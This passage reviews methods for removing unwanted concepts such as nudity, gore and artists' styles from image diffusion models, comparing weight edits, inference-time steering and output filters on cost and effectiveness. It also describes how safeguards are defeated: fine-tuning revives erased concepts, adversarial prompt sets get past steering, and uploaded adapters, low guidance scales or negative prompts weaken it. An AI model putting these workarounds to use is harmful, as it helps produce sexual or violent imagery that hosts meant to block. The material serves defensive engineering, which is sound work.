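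A developer can also try to harden a model after editing it. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) try this with 100 extra training steps, which take about six minutes. They first record the directions in the network's activations that matter for concepts similar to the erased one. During the extra steps, they remove the part of each weight update that lies along those directions.

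They then fine-tuned the models in ten stages and counted a concept as revived when it passed two thresholds, one of them 30% recognition by a classifier. In a model edited with ESD-u, Van Gogh's style came back at stage 6 without hardening, and recognition peaked at 71.4%. Hardening lowered the peak to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold, so the style did not count as revived. With hardening, golf balls still came back, but at stage 4 instead of stage 1. The delay was shorter when the team chose similar things by category, such as tennis balls, instead of by appearance, such as pearls and eggs.

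According to the abstract, hardening ensures that later fine-tuning can't undo the edit, but the golf ball results contradict this. As written, the algorithm restricts only the developer's own extra steps, so people who download the model can fine-tune it without that restriction.

### When the unedited checkpoint is already public

Editing a model's weights does not change the copies of the original that people already have. About three years after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released, Li and colleagues downloaded the unedited model from a public page for their 2025 experiments. Anyone who wants what an edit removed can do the same instead of trying to undo the edit.

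Editing a model after release therefore protects only people who choose the edited file. It does as little as steering does to stop people who want the unsafe version.

Variants made from the original model cause the same problem. Li and colleagues also tested AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion, two widely used community variants of existing models. Editing the official checkpoint doesn't change variants that people have already made from it. A developer that releases several versions of a new model, such as a base version and a faster distilled one, has to edit all of them, because users can pick any version that can still generate the concept.

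Editing the weights also achieves less if another company's unedited model of similar quality is already available, because a person looking for nudity will probably use that one. The edit then withholds only what the new model does better, such as more convincing photographs or closer control over a person's appearance. Filtering a new model's training data has the same limit.

### How much harder does an edit make misuse?

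Users can avoid steering with almost no effort, but if the developer has published only edited weights, they have to restore the concept, find a copy that somebody else has restored, or switch models. That extra work stops many casual attempts. Judging by the I2P counts, someone who only types prompts will get far less nudity, though repeated attempts may still produce some.

The extra effort for a skilled user is hard to quantify because most tests report how often a concept returns, and few report how much work it took to restore it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly an edited model relearns what it lost, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before release. But even a long delay mainly affects the first person who succeeds, because others can simply download the restored checkpoint if that person shares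 it.

An edit is therefore most useful for a new model that is clearly better than the open alternatives and whose unedited weights have never been released or leaked. It probably removes an artist's style more dependably than nudity. Styles returned less often in the November audit, and Van Gogh's style did not return when Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned a model edited with ESD-x, even without hardening. If many users are likely to fine-tune the model, a method like ResAlign is better than an ordinary edit, and the developer should repeat the safety tests after typical fine-tuning. An edit alone is too weak for sexual images of children or of real people, because some users will work hard to restore what it removed. A developer who can't accept that risk has reason to keep the weights private.

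## What does a hosted service gain from adjustable removal, and what does it pay?

A company that hosts an image model can set a different steering strength for each request, which a single edited checkpoint doesn't allow. The main drawback is the added computing time, because many steering methods slow the generation of every image, including harmless ones.

### What a change of strength buys

Schramowski and colleagues published four presets for Safe Latent Diffusion because, as they put it, a professional artist and a four-year-old child have different requirements. For each preset, the table shows the share of I2P images that their classifiers flagged and the FID on COCO captions, where lower is better. The last column shows the higher FIDs that Gandikota and colleagues measured for two of the presets.

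| Preset | Steps before steering starts | Threshold | Images flagged | FID (Schramowski and colleagues) | FID (Gandikota and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 39% | 14.43 | 14.50 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 | 18.71 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 | – |
| Maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 | 25.29 |

The first team found that the maximum preset worsened FID by 4.3 points, and the second team found 10.8. That 6.5-point gap is much larger than the difference between neighbouring presets, which is at most 1.4 points in the first team's figures, so a host can't judge how much a preset will reduce image quality without measuring it on its own system.

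The raw percentages may also understate the benefit. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of harmless pictures, the true shares of inappropriate images would be about 33%, 22%, 11%, 4% and 0%. Moving from medium to strong would then remove more than half of the remaining inappropriate images. This is the most favourable assumption, because it treats every image flagged at the maximum preset as a false alarm.

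With adjustable steering, a host can give an artist the weak preset and run a children's service at maximum strength. The host can also change what the method suppresses, because the safety concept is a line of text. For a medical publisher, it could drop "blood" from the list and keep "nudity". But the host has to know who is using the account, and a preset meant for children doesn't protect a child who is logged in as an adult.

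The share of flagged images also varies by subject. At the strong preset, the classifiers flagged 9% of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts, 17% from its violence prompts and 20% from its shocking prompts. A host with a strict policy on gore may therefore need a stronger setting for it than for nudity.

Other teams found the presets less effective than first reported. Yoon and colleagues measured nudity on I2P at 17.8% without steering and 11.5% at the maximum preset, a reduction of about a third. Schramowski and colleagues had reported a fall from 35% to 6% on the sexual prompts. The teams used different prompts and counted different things as failures, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. Still, a host should not expect the original reduction to hold under its own definition of nudity.

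Yoon and colleagues also found a clearer loss in how well pictures match their prompts. They measured this with TIFA, a score based on a model's answers to questions about whether the picture contains what the prompt describes. The score fell from 0.803 to 0.782 at the medium setting and 0.720 at the maximum.

The presets work less evenly on a newer model. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) tested three of them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On I2P, detected nudity fell from 5.9% to 5.5% at medium, 4.9% at strong and 2.8% at maximum. For cartoon characters, moving from strong to maximum reduced a vision-language model's recognition of the unwanted character from 75% of images to none, but also reduced its recognition of the characters that should have stayed from 80% to 63%.

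A host that offered only these presets on this model would have to choose between removing too little and removing too much. The threshold rises from 0.025 in the strong preset to 1.0 in the maximum preset, so better settings may exist between them, but someone has to find them again for each model.

### What it takes to add a concept

A host's policy may need to change when, for example, an artist objects to imitations or a film studio complains about a new character. Yoon and colleagues measured how long several methods need to prepare for removing nudity, and how long each then takes to generate an image. They used one A6000 graphics card and 100 sampling steps. The storage figures come from Cywiński and Deja, whose own method is SAeUron.

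| Method | Preparation for one concept | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (trained edit) | about 4,500 seconds | 6.78 seconds | 4.3 GB |
| UCE (edit by formula) | about 1 second | 6.78 seconds | 1.7 GB |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | none | 9.82 seconds | a line of text |
| SAFREE | none | 9.85 seconds | a few phrases |
| SAeUron | a search for features | about 10% above the unsteered model | 0.2 GB |

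Steering is clearly faster to prepare than a trained edit, but the weight edit UCE takes only about a second, so speed alone is no reason to choose steering over UCE.

Testing can take much longer than training. At 9.82 seconds per image, repeating Schramowski and colleagues' full I2P test would take about 128 hours on the A6000, compared with 75 minutes to train Erased Stable Diffusion. Even one image per prompt would take almost 13 hours. A host that offers four strengths should test each one and repeat the tests when it changes the list of concepts.

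Storage matters more when customers want different policies. A hundred separate policies would take 430 GB as Erased Stable Diffusion checkpoints and 170 GB as UCE checkpoints. With SAeUron, the host stores the autoencoders once, plus a short list of features and a strength for each concept. However, UCE changes only 2.23% of the model's weights by Yoon and colleagues' count, so storing just those changes would take about 0.04 GB per policy. SPM, which adds small adapters to the network's layers, takes so little space that Cywiński and Deja list it as 0.0 GB.

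Steering saves memory on the graphics card because requests with different steering policies can share one loaded model, whereas each edited checkpoint has to be loaded separately or swapped in. This is a better argument for steering than disk space. Steering also makes it easier to remove several concepts. When Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another, the competing methods increasingly damaged the content they were supposed to keep, while SAeUron damaged it much less.

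### Finding features without generating test images

Of the methods in the table, SAeUron is the least convenient to prepare. For each object, Cywiński and Deja chose the features and the strength by generating images with different combinations and scoring the results. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) replaces most of that work with simple classifiers that run on stored activations.

ESSI starts with a set of prompts that name the concept and generates one image for each, using SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that can work in a single step. A segmentation model then marks the part of each image that shows the concept. If the concept is a bird, patches inside its outline become positive examples, and patches of the surrounding sky or branches become negative ones. Both kinds come from the same images, so their lighting and style are largely the same.

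Next, ESSI ranks the features with SAeUron's score, measured only inside the outlines. It then trains a linear classifier to separate bird patches from the rest using only the top-ranked features, and looks for the smallest number of features that reaches 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of them. Baker caps the number at 64 and finds it by binary search, which takes about six or seven trials instead of 64.

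To set the steering strength, ESSI trains another classifier on the raw activations. It applies the steering formula to stored bird patches that this classifier recognises, then searches for the weakest strength at which the classifier recognises no more than 5% of them. The search starts with the range from 0 to −50 and halves it twelve times, which narrows the strength to within about 0.01.

ESSI takes 27.8 trillion arithmetic operations to find the features for each concept and another 0.1 trillion to set the strength. SAeUron's full search, which does both, takes 250 quadrillion. On a card that performs 30 trillion operations a second, ESSI would need about one second and SAeUron about 2.3 hours. These counts exclude training the autoencoder, which Baker took from earlier work.

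The search that takes less compute removes concepts less reliably. Baker tested 20 kinds of object in 50 styles and counted how often a classifier no longer detected the removed object.

| Search | Operations per concept | Object removed | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic strength | 28 trillion | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| ESSI, strength chosen by generating images | 31 quadrillion | 82.7% | 99.5% |
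| SAeUron, full search | 250 quadrillion | 93.7% | 98.3% |

The automatic version left the object recognisable in about a third of the images, compared with about one in sixteen for the full search. One likely reason is that ESSI checks the concept only at the layer it steers, and Baker notes that later layers and the prompt can bring it back. A host could reasonably start with the automatic version on the day a complaint arrives, then run the slower search.

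### What every image costs

An edited model runs at normal speed, while Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise prediction to the usual two at every step. This raised the measured time from 6.78 to 9.82 seconds. The increase is slightly less than half because some of the work, such as decoding the final picture, happens only once. The times are consistent with about 3.04 seconds for each set of 100 predictions and 0.7 seconds for everything else.

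SAFREE adds 3.07 seconds per image, or about 850 GPU-hours per million images. Halving the number of sampling steps would roughly halve that. The 0.03-second difference between SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion is too small to matter in practice. In the same test, an edited model called CA took 5.94 seconds, although it should do as much work as the other edited models, so timings can vary by most of a second for reasons other than the amount of work.

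Much of the time SAFREE adds looks avoidable. It uses the altered prompt for only the first 5 to 9 steps, but Yoon and colleagues say it compares network features under the two prompts at every step. After the early steps the two prompts are identical, so the comparison changes nothing. If a host skipped it from then on, the added time would fall to about 0.27 seconds per image, or roughly 75 GPU-hours per million images. This assumes that the comparison's extra network run accounts for nearly all of the added time.

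If a policy never changes, a weight edit soon takes less total computing time than steering. Training Erased Stable Diffusion takes 4,500 seconds, which is the time SAFREE adds over about 1,500 images, and a busy service could generate that many in minutes. Steering makes more sense where policies differ between customers or change often. A host could also combine the two, using a weight edit to remove what it never wants to produce and steering for other restrictions.

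A negative prompt adds no time. In Schramowski and colleagues' test, it left 18% of images flagged, about the same as the medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion. Their figures show only the strong and maximum presets reducing inappropriate content more than negative prompts do, although they write that Safe Latent Diffusion does so. If a host used the negative prompt as a safeguard, customers could no longer use it for their own purposes, which would be a drawback.

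SAeUron needs less computation per image because its small autoencoder doesn't require another run of the whole network. An overhead of 10% would add about 0.68 seconds per image on the A6000, or 190 GPU-hours per million images. Training its two autoencoders took 87 hours. If those hours are comparable with hours on the A6000, the time SAeUron saves over the published version of SAFREE would equal its training time after about 130,000 images. A host would have to train new autoencoders when it moved to a new image model.

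An extra prediction adds proportionally more computation on models that need only one run per step, such as FLUX.2 [dev]. Safe Latent Diffusion compares three predictions, so it could triple the network's computation on such a model. For a service built around fast generation, the flexibility might not be worth the delay.

### Spending extra time only when something appears

Most requests to a general image service are harmless, so a host would save a lot of computation by steering only the others. Sakurai and colleagues designed T2S2 to do this by monitoring each image as it forms and steering only if a forbidden concept starts to appear.

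A diffusion model makes this possible because its noise prediction implies a guess at the finished picture. If the unfinished image z is a mixture of α parts picture and σ parts noise, and the model predicts the noise ε, the guess is

ẑ = (z − σ · ε) / α

If a value in the unfinished image is 1.0 and the predicted noise is 0.5, then with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6 the guess is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. Early guesses are blurry but show the main shapes.

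T2S2 converts each guess into a CLIP vector and measures its similarity to a vector for each forbidden concept:

loss = Σ max(0, similarity − τ)

The threshold τ is 0.19. If the similarity is 0.22 for nudity and 0.15 for Mickey Mouse, the loss is 0.03 + 0 = 0.03. If every similarity is below the threshold, the loss is zero and T2S2 leaves the prompt unchanged. Otherwise, it stops at that step, adjusts the text embedding to reduce the loss, and starts again from the same noise with the new embedding. The host limits the number of restarts and the number of adjustments before each one.

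For ordinary COCO captions, the median time stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds regardless of the limits on restarts and adjustments. For prompts written to produce nudity, it rose from 1.91 seconds with one restart and two adjustments to 7.06 seconds with up to ten restarts and three adjustments each. Raising the limits therefore adds almost no delay for ordinary users. Monitoring also takes time, but the comparison doesn't measure how much because every setting includes it.

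If a triggered request takes an extra 5.2 seconds and a third noise prediction would add 0.83 seconds to every image, T2S2 would add less time on average as long as it triggered on fewer than about one request in six. At one request in a hundred, the average image would take only 0.05 seconds longer. The adjustments require more memory than ordinary sampling because the software has to trace how the text embedding affected the guess. A host also needs enough spare capacity for a burst of slow requests.

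T2S2 also preserved other characters much better than Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum preset. At T2S2's higher budget, the vision-language model recognised none of the removed characters. It recognised 79.8% of the others, compared with 84.1% for the unsteered model.

FID (lower is better) was 13.0 with only nudity on the list and 12.8 after the team added Mickey Mouse and Elsa, but it rose to 27.2 when they also added Picasso's style. Sakurai and colleagues suspect that each new concept shrinks the space of allowed pictures until the adjusted prompt no longer resembles anything the model has learned. They added only one style, so the rise may have more to do with Picasso than with the length of the list. A host that wants to block hundreds of artists would first have to check whether longer lists degrade the images.

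### What hosts offer now

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes steering in a live product. A classifier checked each finished image for "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual material. If it found any, the system resubmitted the prompt with a flag that made the sampling process use the same classifier to steer away from such content. This technique is called classifier guidance. At each step, the pipeline calculates which small change to the unfinished image would lower the classifier's score and shifts the image in that direction.

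Like T2S2, this requires extra computation only when a possible problem is detected, although DALL·E 3 had to finish the first image before checking it. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, because the second, steered attempt may still give the user a picture. On one of OpenAI's test sets, the final classifier caught 88.1% of racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others.

OpenAI reported that racy results fell to 0.7% on a set of difficult prompts that didn't ask for racy content. It didn't give the starting rate, and it had also changed several other safeguards, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of steering.

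Replicate also offers steering through a version of Safe Latent Diffusion listed among its models, but the customer decides whether to use it.

The safety settings that hosts offer to developers mostly control filters. For its GPT image models, OpenAI provides a moderation setting with two values, "auto" and the less restrictive "low". In its *Image generation* guide, OpenAI also recommends that developers label each request with a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stays the same for each user. For generated text, OpenAI can return moderation scores with the result, but the scores don't change what the model generates, and the developer decides how to use them.

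| Setting | What it changes | Filter or steering? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation level for images | How restrictive the content checks are | Filter |
| OpenAI's safety identifier | Which end user a request is linked to | Neither |
| OpenAI's moderation scores for text | What the developer learns about a result | Neither |
| Black Forest Labs' controls for gore and some other categories | Which images the service withholds | Filter |
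| DALL·E 3's internal flag | How the model generates the second image | Steering, set by OpenAI's own system |

None of the settings offered to developers works like the presets of Safe Latent Diffusion, which change the picture by degrees. Hosts have practical reasons to prefer filters. A filter works with any image model and adds no predictions to each sampling step. It also produces a clear result that the host can log and explain to a customer, whereas a customer may mistake a steered picture for one that follows the prompt poorly.

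### Having control and using it

A host can see what people ask for and change its safeguards for everyone at once. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI examined more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and found about 3,500 images that contained public figures, some of whom nobody had asked for by name. It then extended its refusals and its list of blocked names, and added a classifier that removes such images after generation. These measures didn't require new weights, and they applied to every user of the launched service. A developer that has released its weights can't see what people ask for or update their copies of the model.

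The same document also shows that OpenAI chose a weaker safeguard than it could have used. Early versions of DALL·E 3 mostly drew people who looked white, young and female unless the prompt specified otherwise. OpenAI tested ways of rewriting prompts to produce more varied people and scored each on how well it followed the company's guidelines. New instructions for ChatGPT scored 64.0, compared with 60.8 for the old ones. Adding a second rewrite by another language model raised the score to between 75 and 77. OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, citing speed, performance and user experience.

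That decision was about bias, but a host faces the same choice with nudity or violence. Stronger steering costs money on every image and annoys some paying customers, and the people it protects may not be customers. A host can raise the strength for a children's service in seconds, but it can lower it for everybody just as quickly, and customers have little means of noticing. An edited checkpoint stays the same until somebody replaces the file, and outsiders who have a copy can test it.

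## How well does steering work when users can only send requests?

Customers of a hosted service can't remove the steering code, so its value depends on how often prompts still produce unwanted images. Steering prevents most of the nudity that ordinary users' prompts would otherwise produce, but far more gets through when people write prompts to defeat it.

### Ordinary prompts

The I2P prompts came from real users who mostly weren't trying to get past a safeguard. On these prompts, CASteer, which subtracts a concept's direction from the network's activations, reduced NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts from 646 to 7. The original 646 included 342 detections of bellies, armpits and feet, which most services wouldn't call nudity. Detections of breasts, buttocks and genitals fell from 304 to 7, a reduction of about 98%.

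SAeUron, which suppresses selected autoencoder features, left 18 detections in the same comparison. Differences this small mean little across papers because published starting counts for the same model and prompts range from 582 to 796.

CASteer was much less effective on other kinds of content. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the steering vectors for I2P's seven categories and steered against all of them at once. The share of images that classifiers flagged fell from 48.9% to 25.6%. For sexual content it fell from 60.2% to 20.7%, but for hate it fell only from 44.2% to 29.0%. Safe Latent Diffusion did better on hate, at 22.5%. Some of the remaining flags are false alarms. Hateful pictures also have little in common visually, unlike pictures of nudity, so a single direction probably describes them poorly.

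Results for artists' styles vary by method. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of pictures meant to imitate him, both without steering and with the medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion. SAFREE, which alters the vectors of suspicious words in the prompt, lowered the rate to 35%, and CASteer lowered it to 25%. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, recognition fell from 80% to 40% with SAFREE and to 5% with CASteer. The test has only 20 prompts per artist, so one picture can change a rate by five percentage points.

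### Prompts written to get through

Researchers have found prompts that bring back suppressed content, and several collections of these prompts now serve as tests. Yoon and colleagues ran four of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of attempts that produced nudity, with I2P for comparison. FID here measures how far ordinary pictures moved from the unsteered model's, so lower is better.

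| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% | 50.5 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% | 36.4 |
| MACE (weight edit) | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 52.2 |

SAFREE looks almost as good as MACE on I2P, but it let through more than twice as much on P4D and three times as much on MMA-Diffusion. MACE damaged ordinary pictures more. Its TIFA score, which measures how well pictures match the prompt, was 0.711, compared with 0.790 for SAFREE and 0.803 for the original model. The maximum preset of Safe Latent Diffusion did about as much damage as MACE and protected far less.

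Not all weight edits share MACE's lead. Erased Stable Diffusion still produced nudity for 75.0% of the P4D prompts, about the same as the maximum preset. RECE, another weight edit, roughly matched SAFREE on those prompts but did worse on MMA-Diffusion.

Most of SAFREE's protection seems to come from flagging the right words. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged words' vectors with empty ones, the attack success rate was 43.0% on P4D, close to the full method's result, and 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion, better than the full method's. A prompt that spreads its meaning over many innocuous words may leave no single word to flag.

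SAFREE also helped on newer models. On P4D, it reduced the share of attempts that worked from 70.9% to 28.5% for SDXL and from 71.5% to 27.1% for Stable Diffusion 3, while TIFA fell by only about 0.01 on each.

### Removing the object and ruining the picture

SAeUron's main results come from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark covering 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. After Cywiński and Deja removed a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of pictures and still recognised other styles in 98.7%. Removing objects succeeded in only 84.2% of pictures, and the classifier's accuracy on styles fell to 76.8%.

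Under these scores, a picture of a grey smear also counts as a successful removal. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with four autoencoders, including one from their own earlier method, SAEmnesia. They used a vision-language model to check the pictures for large blank areas, ghostly outlines and blobs that clashed with the rest of the picture.

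They also tried a method that uses the same features only to find the patches that contain the object, rather than reversing a feature's sign. It overwrites the activations of each of those patches with those of a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the same image. If the prompt asks for a horse in a field, for example, patches of grass and sky replace the horse. This method has no steering strength to tune.

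| Autoencoder | Damaged pictures, steering | Damaged pictures, replacement | Object removed, steering | Object removed, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| Autoencoder for SDXL Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

The vision-language model detected damage in 1% to 2% of pictures without any removal. Strong steering probably caused the rest of the damage by pushing activations outside the range the network normally produces. At SAeUron's median strength, 27.6% of the values fell outside that range. Some steered vectors were about ten times their usual length, and the later layers had never received anything like them in training.

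Eighteen volunteers found the damage in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's steered pictures, compared with 39.5% for the vision-language model. For pictures made by replacement, the rates were 10.0% and 14.0%. In a second study, 26 people compared the two methods side by side. They chose replacement in 95.5% of the judgements that had a winner, but called both pictures bad in about a fifth of all judgements.

Replacement has to cover both the patches where the feature is active and their immediate neighbours. When the neighbours were left out, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. Replacement reduced damage only slightly for dogs, from 56.9% to 52.9%, and left it at 31.4% for people. On I2P, it left 21 nudity detections, compared with 18 for ordinary SAeUron.

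Replacement also didn't improve SAeUron's resistance to hostile prompts. Under attack, SAeUron's success rate at removing objects fell from 83.7% to 34.2% without replacement and from 84.6% to 28.3% with it. Both versions use the same features to detect the object, so a prompt that keeps those features inactive probably defeats both. Cywiński and Deja had reported only a minimal drop under the same kind of attack. Cassano and colleagues followed their set-up but don't explain the discrepancy.

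A host might not mind sending a ruined picture to someone who asked for pornography. The damage matters more when a customer asks for something harmless and triggers the steering by accident. That customer is better served if features that detect well but steer badly are used for detection instead of steering.

### Adjusting the steering as the image forms

Newer methods look at the unfinished image before deciding what to change. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the model's current guess at the finished picture, x̂, as T2S2 does. A safety function g scores that guess, and the pipeline moves the text embedding c in whichever direction raises the score fastest:

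c ← c + ρ · ∇g(x̂)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to c, and ρ is the steering strength. For nudity, g is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for the exposed body parts it detects. For violence, g is the negative of the CLIP similarity between the image and a violent description. Unlike T2S2, the method continues from the same step instead of restarting the image.

On violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the strongest setting reduced the share of images that GPT-4o classified as unsafe from 89% to 30% for FLUX, from 88% to 32% for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96% to 23% for SDXL. CLIP scores on ordinary captions fell by less than one point for all three models. The violence results are more convincing than the nudity results because the steering used CLIP and the evaluation used a different model. The main nudity experiments used NudeNet for both, so any change that kept NudeNet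 from detecting nudity counted as an improvement, even if the nudity was still visible.

Like T2S2, the method needs extra memory. Generating a batch of four images took 45.4 GB with steering, compared with 8.2 GB without it. Lower numerical precision halved the method's memory use with little effect on safety.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes an addition to existing steering methods. Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE use one description of the unwanted concept to determine what to remove, in which direction to push and when to stop. The addition determines these separately at each step. It applies a full correction, a milder one that protects harmless content, or no extra correction, in which case the original method works as usual.

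The choice depends partly on the overlap η between the proposed correction v and a direction h that represents the harmless part of the prompt. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative. Above 0.56, the method rejects the correction. Otherwise, the milder version subtracts part of the overlap:

u = v − (η / 0.56) · (⟨v, h⟩ / ‖h‖²) · h

With v = (1, 2) and h = (1, 0), the overlap is about 0.45 and the result is (0.2, 2). The correction keeps its full size in the second direction and loses most of the part that would have affected harmless content. The method starts fading its corrections after 72% of the sampling steps.

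On 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the addition reduced the share of unsafe images from 60.1% to 16.7% for SAFREE and from 88.1% to 16.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion. Five annotators who didn't know which method had made each image rated 13.1% and 15.3% unsafe, respectively. FID improved with both methods, but CLIP scores fell by about 0.6, so the images followed their prompts slightly less closely. With SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3, the share of unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell fell from 27.8% to 3.8%.

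The gain was smaller across a broader range of content. On CoPro, a test set with the same seven categories as I2P, SAFREE's average fell from 15.3% to 8.8% when a classifier judged the images, but only from 13.0% to 10.7% when the annotators did. The researchers haven't released their code, so a host would have to implement the method from the paper.

A rate of 16.7% per image also understates how often a persistent user can get an unsafe image. If every prompt had that chance of producing one, five attempts would produce at least one 60% of the time. The true average is probably lower, because some prompts produce unsafe images nearly every time and others hardly ever do. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, account for retries by generating five images per prompt and counting the prompt as unsafe if any of them is. A host would do well to use the same measure and limit repeated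 attempts.

Published rates of unsafe images are hard to compare, even when teams use the same model and a prompt collection with the same name. The table shows these rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The last column comes from a timing test that appears to use this collection.

| Method | Yoon and colleagues | *Decoupled Safety Control* | Na and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
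| No safeguard | 83.1% | 79.7% | 92% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 57.0% | 48.1% | 24% |
| SAFREE | 11.4% | 27.8% | 64% |

The first two teams found SAFREE much safer than Safe Latent Diffusion, but Na and colleagues found the opposite. The teams used different sets of prompts and different rules for what counts as nudity, and they may have used different presets. A host choosing between the two methods would have to test both with its own rules.

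### Models that need only a few steps

Many services aim to return images in a second or two, so they use few-step models, which need only one to four sampling steps. Developers make such a model by training a copy of a slower one, the teacher, to do the same denoising in larger steps. Often the copy learns to match the teacher's guided predictions, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo does. This training builds guidance at roughly one strength into the weights, and the pipeline no longer applies it. FLUX.1-dev also has built-in guidance, but it takes the strength as an input and still uses 50 steps by default.

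Ziv and Sharif found that few-step models are often less safe than their teachers, and that cutting the number of steps consistently produced more unsafe images. Weight edits also worked less well on few-step models, whether the researchers edited the teacher before making the few-step copy or edited the copy itself. On FLUX Schnell, the existing edits they tried left at least 16.1% of images unsafe, while their own edit, DICE, left 4.6%. DICE trains on images generated by the few-step model and uses that model's original predictions as the standard for what to preserve.

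Ziv and Sharif tested only edits, but their explanation also raises concerns about steering few-step models with built-in guidance. Erased Stable Diffusion and safety guidance both infer what a concept looks like from the difference between a prediction with the concept and one without it. In these few-step models, Ziv and Sharif found that the difference is larger than in the teacher model and points in another direction. Small changes to the unfinished image or the weights can also drastically alter the model's next prediction. Safety guidance with the teacher's settings would therefore probably push too hard, and partly in the wrong direction.

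Timing is another problem. In a four-step run, Safe Latent Diffusion's medium preset would never get past its warm-up. SAFREE would use its altered prompt at every step, leaving none for the original prompt to restore detail.

Steering a fast model is still possible. When Na and colleagues applied their method to LCM, a few-step model, the share of violent images fell from 98% to 20%. But steering changed LCM's pictures more than those of any of the slower models. On a scale where 1 means identical to the unsteered picture, LCM's pictures averaged 0.48, compared with 0.80 for SDXL's. The autoencoder for SDXL Turbo was much less effective, removing its target from about 14% of pictures.

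### Settings that give control back to users

All these results assume that the user controls only the prompt. Services for artists and developers may offer more settings, some of which can weaken steering.

In Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance scale multiplies both the prompt's effect and the safety term, so a user who lowers the scale weakens both. In the earlier two-number example, lowering it from 7.5 to 2 moves the steered value from −1.5 to −0.4. At a scale of 1, ordinary guidance no longer needs the prediction without a prompt, and a pipeline may skip it to save time. A host has to ensure that its steering code still gets the predictions it needs, and should test the lowest and highest scales it allows. If a preset has a warm-up period, the host should also test the lowest and highest numbers of steps it allows.

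A customer's negative prompt can conflict with the safeguard. If the host uses the negative prompt to suppress nudity, the customer's text will replace the host's unless the pipeline combines them. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the negative prompt available to customers, but their text still helps determine the direction of guidance, so the host should screen it the same way as the main prompt.

Hosts give up the most control when they let customers upload adapters, which are small files of weight changes that teach a model a new style, character or subject. A common kind replaces a layer's weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. A customer who can upload an adapter therefore has some of the control of someone who has downloaded the checkpoint.

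The steering code still runs with an adapter loaded, but it uses directions that the host measured on the original weights. Suppose the original model represents a concept along (1, 0), so the host subtracts everything along that direction. If an adapter makes the layer represent the same concept along (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction removes the 0.6 and leaves the 0.8. Even an adapter trained for an innocent purpose can cause this.

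A host can limit the risk by offering only adapters that it has tested with steering switched on. If users can upload adapters, the host needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's internal directions, such as an output filter.

### Altering a picture or withholding it

An output filter examines the finished picture, so it works the same way whatever prompt, setting or adapter produced it. Its false alarms are worse for customers than unnecessary steering, but a picture that is still unsafe after steering reaches the customer unless something else blocks it.

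A detector can also work before the picture is finished. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the two runs that classifier-free guidance already makes at each step. They subtract the network's internal values without the prompt from those with it:

D = H(prompt) − H(∅)

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, the pipeline records the mean and root mean square of D for each channel, a feature the network computes at every position. The mean shows which way the prompt pushes a channel on average, and the root mean square shows how strongly it pushes, even where opposite pushes in different parts of the image cancel out. After step 15, a linear classifier trained on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones decides once whether the pipeline stops or finishes the image with no changes.

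The team tested five models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the newer Z-Image. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless requests, the detector caught between 92.4% and 95.8% of unsafe ones, depending on the model. Three classifiers that use only the prompt caught between 25% and 43%. The detector did worst on MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it caught 78.4%. Stopping generation early saved 61% to 72% of the time an image normally takes.

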